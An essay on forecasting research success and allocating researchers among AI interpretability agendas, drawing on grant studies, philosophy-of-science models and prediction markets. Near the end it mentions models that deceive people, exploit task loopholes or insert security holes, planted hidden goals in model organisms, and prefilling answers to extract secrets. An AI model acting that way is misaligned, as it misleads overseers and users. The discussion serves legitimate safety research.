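Wen and colleagues say that the untrained models did no better than random guessing, but this slightly understates their performance. Each question was asked twice, with the two methods in opposite orders, and a model got credit only if it picked the right method both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, not 50%. The untrained models may have been better at predicting than their scores suggest, and some of the improvement from training may have come from answering more consistently.

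Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and gave each a topic they knew. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. Counting only the answers of the person who turned out to be best on each topic raised the figure to 60%. The trained system got 64.4%.

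Those percentages mean the majority got 22 of the 45 pairs right, the best individuals 27 and the system 29. Random guessing would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time, so the system probably had some skill on these questions. But a gap of seven pairs is too small to establish how much better it is than experts. The result does show that expertise gave people little or no advantage on these questions. Many of the experts preferred mathematically complicated ideas that didn't work, a mistake the trained system mostly avoided.

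*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained for the task can match or beat much larger general-purpose ones at forecasting which research ideas will do better. The training data came from public leaderboards for language tasks. The researchers haven't yet tested how much these forecasts help people choose which ideas to work on.

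### Whether a project will succeed

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed research ideas from a short proposal to a finished project. Experts had already rated the ideas, some written by people and some by a language model. The team then randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

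Based on the proposals, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to score 6.0 for effectiveness on a ten-point scale and the human ideas 4.8. After the experiments, the human ideas still scored 4.8, but the AI's had fallen to 4.1. With so few projects, the AI's slightly lower average could be due to chance.

The ratings also barely predicted which ideas within each group would turn out well. For effectiveness, the correlation between scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.17 for the AI's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.) For excitement about the AI's ideas it was −0.32, so proposals rated more exciting beforehand tended to score lower afterward. But with only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 in either direction to be clearly different from zero, so the study rules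 out very good forecasting but not modest skill.

The reviewers' comments suggest why the ratings were uninformative. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. One admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict." After the experiments, they noticed that a method was expensive, used the wrong metrics or lacked proper baselines, problems that almost nobody had mentioned when reading the proposals. Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders developed in a similar way, as researchers worked on the method for years before anyone ran the important comparisons.

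Wen and colleagues tested their trained system on 33 unpublished ideas from the same line of research, asking it to predict whether each would beat its baseline. It was right about 21 of them. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and if most of the ideas failed, always predicting that the baseline would win would also have scored well. The result is promising, but it is too early to let such a system decide which projects go ahead.

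### Grant scores and range restriction

The largest body of evidence about projects comes from the NIH, which has scientists review grant applications. It converts their scores into percentiles, with 0 the best, and generally funds applications in order until the money runs out. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared the scores of 137,215 funded projects with what the projects later produced. Projects with scores about ten points worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents, after controlling for the applicant's earlier publications, grants, career stage and university. Reviewers therefore seemed to learn something from the proposal that wasn't on the applicant's CV. The gap was larger, at 22%, for papers among the 0.1% most cited, which suggests reviewers have some ability to recognise research that might be unusually influential.

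Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 projects with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. When a project with above-average citations is compared with one with below-average citations, the more cited project has the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 projects with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

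Part of the explanation is *range restriction*, which means that a useful score can look useless when everyone being compared has a similar one. Suppose that reviewers rate eight proposals from 1 to 8, with 8 the best, and a funder pays for all of them:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers produced | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The correlation between ratings and papers is 0.88. The top four proposals produce an average of seven papers each, and the bottom four produce 2.5. Suppose the funder pays only for the top four, among which the correlation is zero. An evaluator who looked only at funded projects would miss that the reviewers had kept out the four worst proposals, and would conclude that their ratings were no better than chance.

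For a straight-line relationship with even scatter, a standard formula gives the size of the effect:

r_selected = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by that among all applicants. Percentiles are evenly spread, so for the top fifth u = 0.2. If r were 0.4, the correlation in the top fifth would be

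0.2 × 0.4 / √(1 − 0.16 + 0.0064) ≈ 0.09

Fang and colleagues found almost exactly this for citations. Their result is therefore compatible with reviewers having a moderate ability to judge the whole pool of applications. It can't show that reviewers have this ability, because nobody knows what most of the rejected projects would have produced.

Range restriction doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Li and Agha also studied only funded projects, and a rough calculation from their averages puts the correlation in their sample at only about 0.1. The two teams also emphasised different things. Even in the narrower group, a score ten points worse went with about 96 fewer citations on average, a large difference given that the average project in the larger sample had 291. But the standard deviation in that sample was 574, and the score explained little of that variation, so it was much more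 useful for predicting the average of a large group of projects than the result of any one project.

### Whole agendas

There is much less evidence about predicting research agendas, and most of it comes from forecasts about technologies. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived on time. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, and he thought steady long-term trends had made those fields easier to predict. A steady trend also made the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders easy to predict.

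The Japanese government has surveyed experts about future technologies every few years since 1971. More than 20 years after the first survey, evaluators judged that roughly two-thirds of the developments it covered had been at least partly realised, but only a little over a quarter had been fully realised. The experts' accuracy therefore depends on how partly realised developments are counted.

A technology can also arrive even if a research agenda aimed at it fails, so a forecast about the technology isn't quite a forecast about the agenda. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that reasoned by formal logic and could converse with people. Someone who predicted conversational computers was eventually right, but those computers came decades later and from neural networks. Similarly, people might one day reliably detect deception in AI systems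 without any help from interpretability research.

Forecasts of an agenda's individual projects aren't enough to produce a good forecast of the whole agenda. If an agenda needs five independent projects to succeed and each has a 70% chance, the agenda has a 17% chance (0.7⁵). If the true chance for each project is 80%, the agenda has a 33% chance, so a modest error about each project nearly doubles the answer. If any one of five independent projects is enough and each has a 20% chance, the agenda has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). A forecaster therefore needs to know how the projects depend on each other, and often the field hasn't worked that out. Nobody may have thought of some of the later projects yet, either.

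Forecasters also can't get much practice. Judging a forecaster can take dozens of independent forecasts, so if each agenda takes ten years, no individual will have a meaningful track record. Researchers could collect forecasts about many agendas at once, but agendas in the same field aren't independent, because one change in how companies build AI could make several interpretability agendas fail together.

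### What carries over to interpretability

Evidence from single experiments is most relevant to predicting whether interpretability methods will beat baselines. Wen and colleagues asked which of two methods would do better on fixed benchmarks, and a trained model could perhaps help answer the same kind of question about interpretability methods. However, they removed papers on "understanding" and "rethinking" from their data, which probably excluded most interpretability research. Their system also needed thousands of past comparisons, and interpretability has few that use trusted metrics. Testing the system on unpublished interpretability results would be easy and would give better evidence than its accuracy on jailbreaks.

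For the more ambitious goals, such as fully understanding a neural network, it is hard even to say what the forecaster should predict. Success is hard to define even for replicating an experiment, which is a much more specific goal. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), also from the SCORE programme, compares 13 reasonable ways to decide whether a replication has succeeded. The estimated success rate ranges from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on which one is used.

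Range restriction probably affects debates about agendas too. Sparse autoencoders, weight-sparse models and probes all attracted funding and capable researchers because many people already thought they were promising. Experts might be good at rejecting hopeless ideas but unable to rank the serious ones. If so, asking a famous researcher which of three respected agendas is most likely to succeed probably wouldn't help much. The researcher's opinion that a fourth agenda is hopeless might be more useful.

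Traders were too optimistic in the replication markets and in the two interpretability markets that have closed. This is also a reason to suspect that other forecasts about interpretability are too high, though it doesn't show that all of them are. The replication traders overestimated how many published findings were sound, and published findings aren't typical because journals prefer striking positive results. A researcher's expectations for her own agenda may be biased for other reasons, such as having spent years on it.

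Weak forecasts are still useful, but more so to funders who back many agendas than to researchers who join one. Suppose a forecaster can distinguish a group of agendas that succeeds 12% of the time from one that succeeds 10% of the time. A funder who backs 100 agendas from the better group can expect two more successes than from the other group. A researcher who joins a single agenda will probably see it fail either way.

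## How to divide researchers among agendas that may fail

A field can back several agendas at once without knowing which will succeed, but it has to decide how many people should work on each. If everyone joins the agenda that looks most likely to succeed, the last people to join may add very little, and nobody will be working on an alternative if it fails.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example. In the 1780s, chemists were choosing between the old theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49, and then an experiment reverses the numbers. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch to Lavoisier's as soon as the result is known. Each chemist's choice is sensible, but both before and after the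 experiment, nobody is developing the other theory, which is almost as likely to be right.

Kitcher also discusses a real case, continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that moving a continent would take impossibly large forces. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on the idea anyway, and the continents turned out to move. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because these geologists persisted, even if the evidence at the time was against them. A geologist could have believed that drift was probably false and still had a good reason to pursue it, because so many others were already working on the assumption that continents stay put.

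### Return functions

Kitcher's model gives each method a *return function*, which is the probability that the method succeeds if n people work on it. In one version this is

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance of success with unlimited people and k measures how quickly extra people help. Each person adds less than the one before. If N people choose between two methods with the same k, the best number for the more promising one is

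n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

The field should therefore divide its researchers between the two methods whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. With 40 people and k = 1/20, kN is 2, so some people should work on the less promising method as long as the other is less than e² (about 7.4) times as promising. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, but he says this only simplifies the algebra.

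### Forty researchers and two agendas

Real agendas also differ in how many people they can use. Suppose that 40 researchers choose between a large agenda, A, and a small one, B. If n people work on an agenda, its chance of success is

A: a(1 − e^(−n/20))

B: 0.1(1 − e^(−n/5))

Agenda B has at most a 10% chance of success, but five researchers bring it to 63% of that limit. Agenda A needs 20 researchers to reach 63% of its own limit, a, which is the number people disagree about.

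The expected number of successes is highest when one more person would add the same amount to either agenda. If m people work on B and the rest on A, that happens when

(a/20) e^(−(40−m)/20) = (0.1/5) e^(−m/5)

so m = 4(2 + ln(0.4/a))

| Limit for A (a) | Best number for B | Expected successes with that division | Expected successes with everyone on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 12 | 0.204 | 0.130 |
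| 0.30 | 9 | 0.320 | 0.259 |
| 0.45 | 7 or 8 | 0.439 | 0.389 |

Tripling the estimate for A moves only about four people from B to A. Getting the estimate wrong also does little harm. If a is really 0.15 but the field believes it is 0.45 and puts 8 people on B instead of 12, expected successes fall from 0.204 to 0.200. Putting everyone on A would be far worse. Tripling the value of success at A has the same effect on the best division as tripling its probability, so disagreements about value also move few people.

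The example also shows that the agenda more likely to succeed isn't always the one where another researcher would help most. Suppose that a is 0.30, with 35 people on A and 5 on B. A then has a 25% chance of success and B has a 6% chance. But a 36th person on A would add about 0.25 percentage points to its chance, while a sixth person on B would add 0.67 points. A's 35 researchers contribute an average of 0.7 points each, so a funder who used this *average* value instead of the *marginal* value would overestimate the next researcher's contribution almost threefold.

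### When an agenda needs a minimum team

The reassuring result depends on the shape of the curves, in which even one person working on B does some good. Suppose instead that B has no chance of succeeding with fewer than 20 people, perhaps because it needs a lot of specialised software, and a 10% chance with 20 or more.

| Limit for A (a) | Nobody on B | 10 people on B | 20 people on B |
|---|---|---|---|
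| 0.30 | 0.259 | 0.233 | 0.290 |
| 0.45 | 0.389 | 0.350 | 0.384 |

The best number for B is now either 20 or zero, and it switches between them when a is about 0.43. Near that point, a small change in the estimate of a would move half the field, although the two choices are almost equally good there. Compromising by giving B ten people would be a serious mistake, because it takes them away from A and gains nothing.

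In Kitcher's less abrupt version, adding researchers raises a method's chance of success slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again until the method has a full team and its chance reaches a maximum. With a share s of its full team, a method has 3s² − 2s³ times its maximum chance. A tenth of the team therefore gives it less than 3% of the maximum, and half the team gives it half. If each method needs less than half the available workforce, the field can staff both fully. If either needs the whole workforce or more, Kitcher concludes that everyone should join the more promising one.

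Interpretability probably has agendas of both shapes. One person can train a probe on a public model in a few days, so a probing agenda can use small additions. Weight-sparse models are so expensive to train that a half-funded attempt to build a large one might produce very little.

### Rewards that spread people out

No central authority assigns researchers to agendas, so a good division has to come from their own choices. Kitcher suggests that ambition can help. If whoever succeeds wins a prize, and everyone working on the successful method is equally likely to win it, each researcher's chance is p(n)/n, where p(n) is the probability that a method succeeds with n people working on it. That chance falls as a method gets crowded, so some researchers will prefer a less popular one.

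In the 40-researcher example, prize-seekers would settle with 20 people on B if a is 0.15, 11 if it is 0.30, and 6 if it is 0.45. In all three cases, this is better than everyone joining A. However, tripling the estimate for A moves 14 people, while the best division would move only four. Prize-seekers respond to an agenda's average value per person, because they share the prize with everyone already there, but the best division depends on how much value one more person would add. A field of ambitious people may therefore react too strongly to changes in opinion about which agenda is promising.

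Ambition is a poor way to divide researchers when an agenda needs a minimum number of people, because the first person to leave the popular agenda gains nothing. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction in roughly this way, though it aimed to do more useful work rather than to win a prize.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applies similar reasoning to the priority rule, the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that the rule helps society distribute scientists efficiently. He finds that, compared with rewarding people for what they add to their project's chance of success, it draws more of them to the project with the better prospects. That is an advantage if a second success is worth little. In the 40-researcher example,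 if only one success is useful and the agendas succeed or fail independently, the best number for B falls from 9 to 8 when a is 0.30, and to 6 when a is 0.45.

Rubin and Schneider (2020) argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that the priority rule can also put some scientists at a disadvantage because of the way news spreads among them. The rule suits interpretability less well than it suits a race to find the structure of a molecule, because a second, independent method of detecting deception would be very useful. Auditors could check one method against the other.

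A more basic problem is that researchers need to know how many others are working on each project. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a harder one that needed more people. When everyone could see what everyone else was doing, most correctly chose the harder project. When each could see only nearby colleagues, more chose the easy one, because a scientist who sees only a few people on a project overestimates how much difference one more will make. When their view was narrow enough, nobody worked on the harder project.

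Disagreement about how hard the projects were did less damage. In the main version of this test, between 1% and 7% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project, though about 17% did in one run with only 50 scientists. These results suggest that regularly counting who is working on what might improve the division of researchers more than further debate about each agenda's chances.

Muldoon and Weisberg also question what a project's chance of success means. No number of chemists working on the phlogiston theory would have discovered how burning works, so their real chance was zero. A figure such as 25% must therefore describe what people know about a project, not the project itself. The calculation still works if people treat the figures as bets, but they will often disagree about what the bets should be.

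### Exploring without a map

In Kitcher's model, scientists choose from a fixed list of methods, but interpretability researchers often don't know their options until somebody has explored the field. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents a research topic as a landscape. Each location is an approach, which combines questions, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. The location's height is the importance of what that approach would reveal. Scientists start on flat ground and don't know where the hills are.

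The simulation included three kinds of scientist. "Controls" ignored everyone else and tried to climb. "Followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided them. Groups of followers did worse than controls, while groups of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture was ideal in many fields. But Thoma (2013), in *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, points out that their results suggest it would be even better if everyone were a maverick.

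The simulation's original code also had errors in two of the three strategies, which Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) reported in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. Under the published rule, controls on flat ground should have kept walking, but in the code they stood still 98% of the time.

Groups of ten controls had taken an average of 6,075 steps to find both peaks. Alexander and colleagues found that ten scientists who wandered at random until they reached a slope took 249. The comparison slightly favours the wanderers because they could tell which way was uphill once they reached a slope, while the controls had to find out by trial and error. But this advantage can't explain most of a 24-fold difference. Scientists who walked in straight lines and never tried to climb also beat the controls, averaging 1,855 steps.

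So the mavericks' large advantage came partly from being compared with scientists who were barely moving. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reports that the original results can be reproduced in another programming language, but that small changes to the scientists' rules can make an important difference. Pöyhönen's *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (2016) extended the model and found that a mixture of strategies helped only when the problems were hard enough.

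Interpretability is probably hard enough, but the model is a weak reason to give any particular share of the field's funding to mavericks. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on how important each finding is. Researchers in ambitious and pragmatic interpretability disagree about this, so a finding that one group considers important may seem unimportant to the other.

### How long to keep an unpopular idea alive

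Dividing researchers is useful only if they eventually learn from the results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how a community can settle on the wrong answer too early, and his main example is the stomach ulcer. Some doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a respected specialist examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria living there, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers abandoned the idea and worked on stomach acid for decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that bacteria were the main cause.

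In Zollman's model, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods. One works 50% of the time and the other 50.1%, but they don't know which is better. They use whichever method they think is better, share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs. If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can lead the whole community to drop the better method. Nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, misleading results spread more slowly, and somebody is more likely to keep using the better method until its advantage becomes clear.

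Zollman concludes that a community needs diversity, but only for a while. Scientists can also stay diverse by being stubborn. But when they were both stubborn and poorly informed, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with many other settings and found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was difficult, with few scientists, little data in each round and two methods that were almost equally good. In groups of ten, the benefit disappeared once the better method worked 52.5% of the time. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, a fully connected community found the better method in 99.12% of runs and took an average of 20 rounds to agree. A sparsely connected one found it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

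All the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss support the need for temporary diversity. They see better ways to get it than keeping scientists ignorant of each other's results. For example, some scientists could keep testing the less popular option, or the community could require more data before anyone rejects it. But Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a community diverse can also stop it from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

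Researchers can easily run many comparisons to answer a narrow question about interpretability methods, such as whether sparse autoencoders or ordinary probes are better at detecting harmful requests. They have little reason to keep half the field on the worse method. Choosing among whole agendas is closer to the hard cases in Zollman's model, because the community is small, useful results are rare, and nearly everyone reads the same papers and forum posts. A few disappointing results could plausibly make too many people leave an agenda at once.

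In the discussion of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, as long as both kept publishing. The labs would then be trying different approaches while still sharing their evidence. Another commenter said that "promising" should mean that an agenda could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, a couple of bad years would not be enough reason for everyone to abandon an agenda.

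### How AI safety researchers and money are spread

Counts of AI safety researchers are rough. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Nanda's 2025 figure of a couple of hundred interpretability researchers would be about a third of the technical total.

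That fraction could easily be wrong. Nanda may have included part-time researchers and people who study interpretability for reasons other than safety, and McAleese may have missed many academics. The interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025 drew about as many people as McAleese counted in all of technical AI safety, so the fraction depends heavily on who counts as a member of the field.

The information about money is worse, because AI companies don't generally publish how they divide their safety budgets. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. It listed seven of the 21 under "model transparency", and most of those were kinds of interpretability. The list shows the funder's interests but not how much each area received.

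Commercial investment can be much larger. Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million, nearly four times what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on all 21 areas. Most of that money was never available to other kinds of safety research, since investors hope to profit from selling interpretability. The investment still affects how safety funders should spend their own money, because a charitable grant adds less if companies will pay for the same work anyway.

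### Whether interpretability is crowded

Segerie argued in 2023 that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work, and that it was safer to spread researchers across several agendas. He was less sure that too many senior researchers were working on interpretability. He also thought governance was neglected compared with technical research. McAleese's later figures suggest that the gap between the number of people working on each had narrowed a lot by 2025, but they don't show whether the funding gap had narrowed.

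Part of Segerie's evidence came from final projects at ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety. Someone who had run the course objected that it used those projects to teach engineering and teamwork, so they didn't show what students would work on later. Another commenter thought juniors chose interpretability because it was almost the only thing they could work on productively. If that is right, many of them would have achieved less elsewhere, and crowding in interpretability does less harm than the headcount suggests.

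Ngo shared Segerie's concern about junior researchers and blamed a shortage of good alternatives. He thought the best way to correct the balance was to explain clearly why other research directions were worth working on. Gao worries instead that researchers are giving up on ambitious interpretability, when the point of research is to make "big bets with big payoffs".

These views are more compatible than they sound, because interpretability includes several agendas. Too many people could be training slightly different sparse autoencoders while too few are trying to explain a 432-parameter network.

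An area can have a large share of researchers without being crowded. In the 40-researcher example, the best division puts between 28 and 33 people on A. A third of technical safety researchers could be too many for interpretability or too few, depending on what the next person would add. A funder could get some evidence by comparing the results of the proposals it only just accepted in each area. If those in interpretability achieved much less than those in other safety research, that would be a good reason to move money to the other research.

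Spreading people across several interpretability agendas may also give less protection against failure than it appears to. If two agendas each have a 20% chance of success and are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. If they depend on the same assumption and always succeed or fail together, the chance is still only 20%. Many interpretability methods assume that networks represent concepts as directions. Testing a model's behaviour doesn't depend on that assumption, so if researchers doubt it, some of them should keep working on behavioural tests.

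Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, discusses how hard it is in practice to transfer scientists from one method to another, and stresses training and recruitment instead. In AI safety, recruitment could quickly change how researchers are divided among agendas. If McAleese's estimates are right, the number of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, so at least half of those working in 2025 had joined in that time. The field could therefore reduce interpretability's share a good deal without asking anyone to leave it, by attracting more of the next few hundred newcomers to other work.

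## Whether debates over agendas should guide a researcher's choice

A funder can support many agendas at once, but a researcher usually has to pick one and work on it for years. Most of what she reads while deciding will be arguments about whether the agenda can succeed. She also needs to know what her own work would add, and she may not be able to learn that even from a good forecast of the agenda's success.

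### Pursuit and belief

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true for now, and *pursuing* it, which means working on it to see what it can achieve. He thought scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems so far, but could reasonably pursue the one making the fastest progress. Suppose an old approach in chemistry has solved 100 problems and solves two more each year, while a new one has solved ten and solves six more each year. A chemist could sensibly teach the old approach and do her research on the new one.

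Under Laudan's rule, someone could join an ambitious interpretability agenda while believing that nobody will fully explain a large model. But the rule helps only if people measure progress by the problems that matter, and the speed of progress is easy to misjudge. In mid-2024, sparse autoencoders were getting steadily better at reconstructing activations, and a researcher following the rule might have joined that work just before comparisons with simpler methods gave disappointing results.

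The American philosopher Charles Peirce had earlier argued that scientists should often start with a hypothesis that takes little time and money to test, even if it is unlikely, because ruling it out leaves fewer possibilities to consider. More recently, Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer argued that the bacterial theory of ulcers was still worth pursuing after a flawed 1954 study seemed to refute it. A doctor at the time could have agreed that the theory was worth pursuing and still thought that acid was the more likely cause.

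### What Gao's market can tell a researcher

Leo Gao wanted to use his prediction market on ambitious interpretability succeeding by 2028 to learn whether people think it is a good research direction. One reader objected that the research could be worthwhile even if it doesn't succeed by then. The reader doubted anyone would have a fully understandable model by 2028 but expected the ideas developed along the way to help. For example, sparse autoencoders rely on assumptions about how networks arrange their activations, and a rigorous study of small networks could show whether those assumptions are right.

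Gao replied that a market needs a clear line somewhere and encouraged the reader to create another market about whatever he cared about. The reader said he didn't care about prediction markets. He worried that people treat a low chance of full understanding as a reason not to try, and he had thought Gao was doing the same.

The reader is right that a low price doesn't show that the agenda is a bad one to join. Suppose that ambitious interpretability has a 2% chance of full success, worth 100 units, and a 40% chance of producing useful by-products, worth 5 units. A pragmatic agenda has a 50% chance of a result worth 6 units. If another researcher would make the same proportional difference to either agenda, she should compare

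ambitious: 0.02 × 100 + 0.40 × 5 = 4

pragmatic: 0.50 × 6 = 3

Half of the ambitious agenda's value comes from by-products, which the market price doesn't reflect. The price still matters, because the pragmatic agenda would be the better choice if the chance of full success were below 1%. But a fall from 4% to 2% should not change the researcher's choice, and prices in a thinly traded market are too imprecise to reliably distinguish 2% from 1%. The market would also count success in 2032 as failure because it came after the deadline, though it might be worth nearly as much to her as success before the deadline.

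A market could instead be used to estimate how much difference more support would make, with one price for the chance of success if an agenda gets a certain grant and another for the chance if it doesn't. But the gap between the prices can be misleading when agendas with good early results are more likely to get the grant. Suppose that an agenda has a 30% chance of success if its early results are good and 10% if they are bad, that both kinds of result are equally likely, and that the grant makes no difference. If the funder pays after 80% of good early results and 20% of bad ones, the agenda succeeds 26% of the time with the grant and 14% without it. Even accurate prices would then make a useless grant appear to nearly double the chance of success. The funder could avoid this by deciding some grants by lottery and cancelling the bets on all the others.

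Prediction market prices can also affect the outcomes that traders are betting on. If researchers avoid agendas with low prices, those agendas become less likely to succeed, and the traders appear to have had more foresight than they did.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the most detailed published advice from any team in the field on choosing what to work on. It explains why Nanda's team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own, and found that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most. Today's models reason at length, use tools and act over many steps, and they choose words partly at random at each step, which makes the process harder to trace. Larger autoencoders continued to reveal concepts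 that smaller ones had missed, but a significant error showed no sign of disappearing.

The team also saw new opportunities. Current models sometimes deceive people or exploit loopholes in their tasks, so researchers can study behaviour that was hypothetical a few years ago. They can also train a *model organism*, a model with a planted fault, and check their conclusions against that fault.

Google DeepMind's team says it can't rule out that ambitious interpretability will succeed with more time and investment, and it wants some people to keep trying. It claims that the next researcher deciding what to work on would probably achieve more with pragmatic work, not that ambitious work will fail. This is partly because the team thinks curiosity-driven basic science attracts more people than its value justifies, since researchers enjoy it.

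This advice could go out of date if enough people follow it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were doing pragmatic interpretability. If there were about 200 interpretability researchers, that is 15% to 30% of them, which fits the team's impression that most of the field was doing something else. The boundary of pragmatic interpretability is vague, though. The estimate also dates from around the time the team published its advice, so a researcher choosing in late 2026 would need a newer count.

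The advice also depends on two stated assumptions. The team's priority is making sure artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) turns out well, and it wants research to be useful within about ten years. It gives particular weight to the possibility that such AI arrives in two to five years. Someone who mainly wants to understand neural networks, or who is confident that such AI is decades away, has less reason to follow the advice, although the team thinks she should still test her ideas on objective tasks.

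### Comparative advantage

Nanda says his team chooses projects through a series of filters. The team starts with everything that might help, then narrows the list to what seems essential to a good outcome, then to what interpretability researchers are especially well placed to do, and finally to what it can study on today's models.

The *comparative advantage* of interpretability researchers, to use a term from economics, is what they do best relative to the alternatives. The team's list of its own strengths extends beyond mechanistic interpretability and includes manipulating a model's internals, investigating a single strange behaviour in depth, and finding explanations that nobody had thought to look for. Suppose a company catches its model inserting security holes into important code. The model might be malicious or merely confused, and the company would need a careful case for one explanation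 before deciding what to do. Nanda thinks interpretability researchers are well suited to building that case, even if they end up doing it by rewriting prompts.

Personal fit also matters. The team accepts that people are often more productive when they find their work beautiful, and it thinks many pragmatic projects can offer that beauty. A forecast for the whole agenda leaves all of this out. Two researchers could agree that an agenda has a 10% chance of success and sensibly make opposite choices, because one of them would be much better at the work.

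### From a goal to a two-week test

Instead of trying to forecast the distant future, the team relies on frequent tests. A focused project works like this:

1. Start with an account of how the research could help, and choose a goal that would be a real step forward. The team calls this goal a North Star.
2. Find a proxy task on today's models. The researcher should ask whether success at the task would really convince her that she had moved toward the goal.
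3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. Develop something more complicated only if those fail.
4. Check for signs of progress after a period set in advance. The team aims for two weeks. If there are none, try another approach to the same problem or drop it.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed roughly this path in a project the team supervised. They wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For the proxy task, they put the cue in every training example and, without changing the data, tried to stop the model from learning it. Several ideas failed, but removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training worked.

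Exploratory projects begin with curiosity, and researchers choose the task later. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason at length with the model it was built from. The two differed most at the beginnings of certain sentences, such as those starting with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When given the word "Wait", the original model could continue reasonably well. This suggested that it was able to backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the original model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody would have chosen this test at the start, because it depended on what they had found.

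A proxy can stop representing the goal. The team's own example is a lie detector that catches only a model that writes "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss any competent liar. Even the Anthropic exercise with the planted hidden goal was an imperfect proxy, because the training data contained obviously suspicious documents and some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for them. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's essay gave another example. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first words of its answer. This works well now, but a more capable model might recognise the trick, so a comparison on current models could favour a method that is about to stop working.

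The time limit can also end a good project too soon. If a project hasn't found a proxy task, the team recommends extending it only once, for a fixed period. Christina Lu's project with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two. The researchers then found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent its usual helpful character. They asked only afterwards whether holding the activations at a high value along that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. A strict limit of two weeks with one two-week extension might have ended the project before they found anything.

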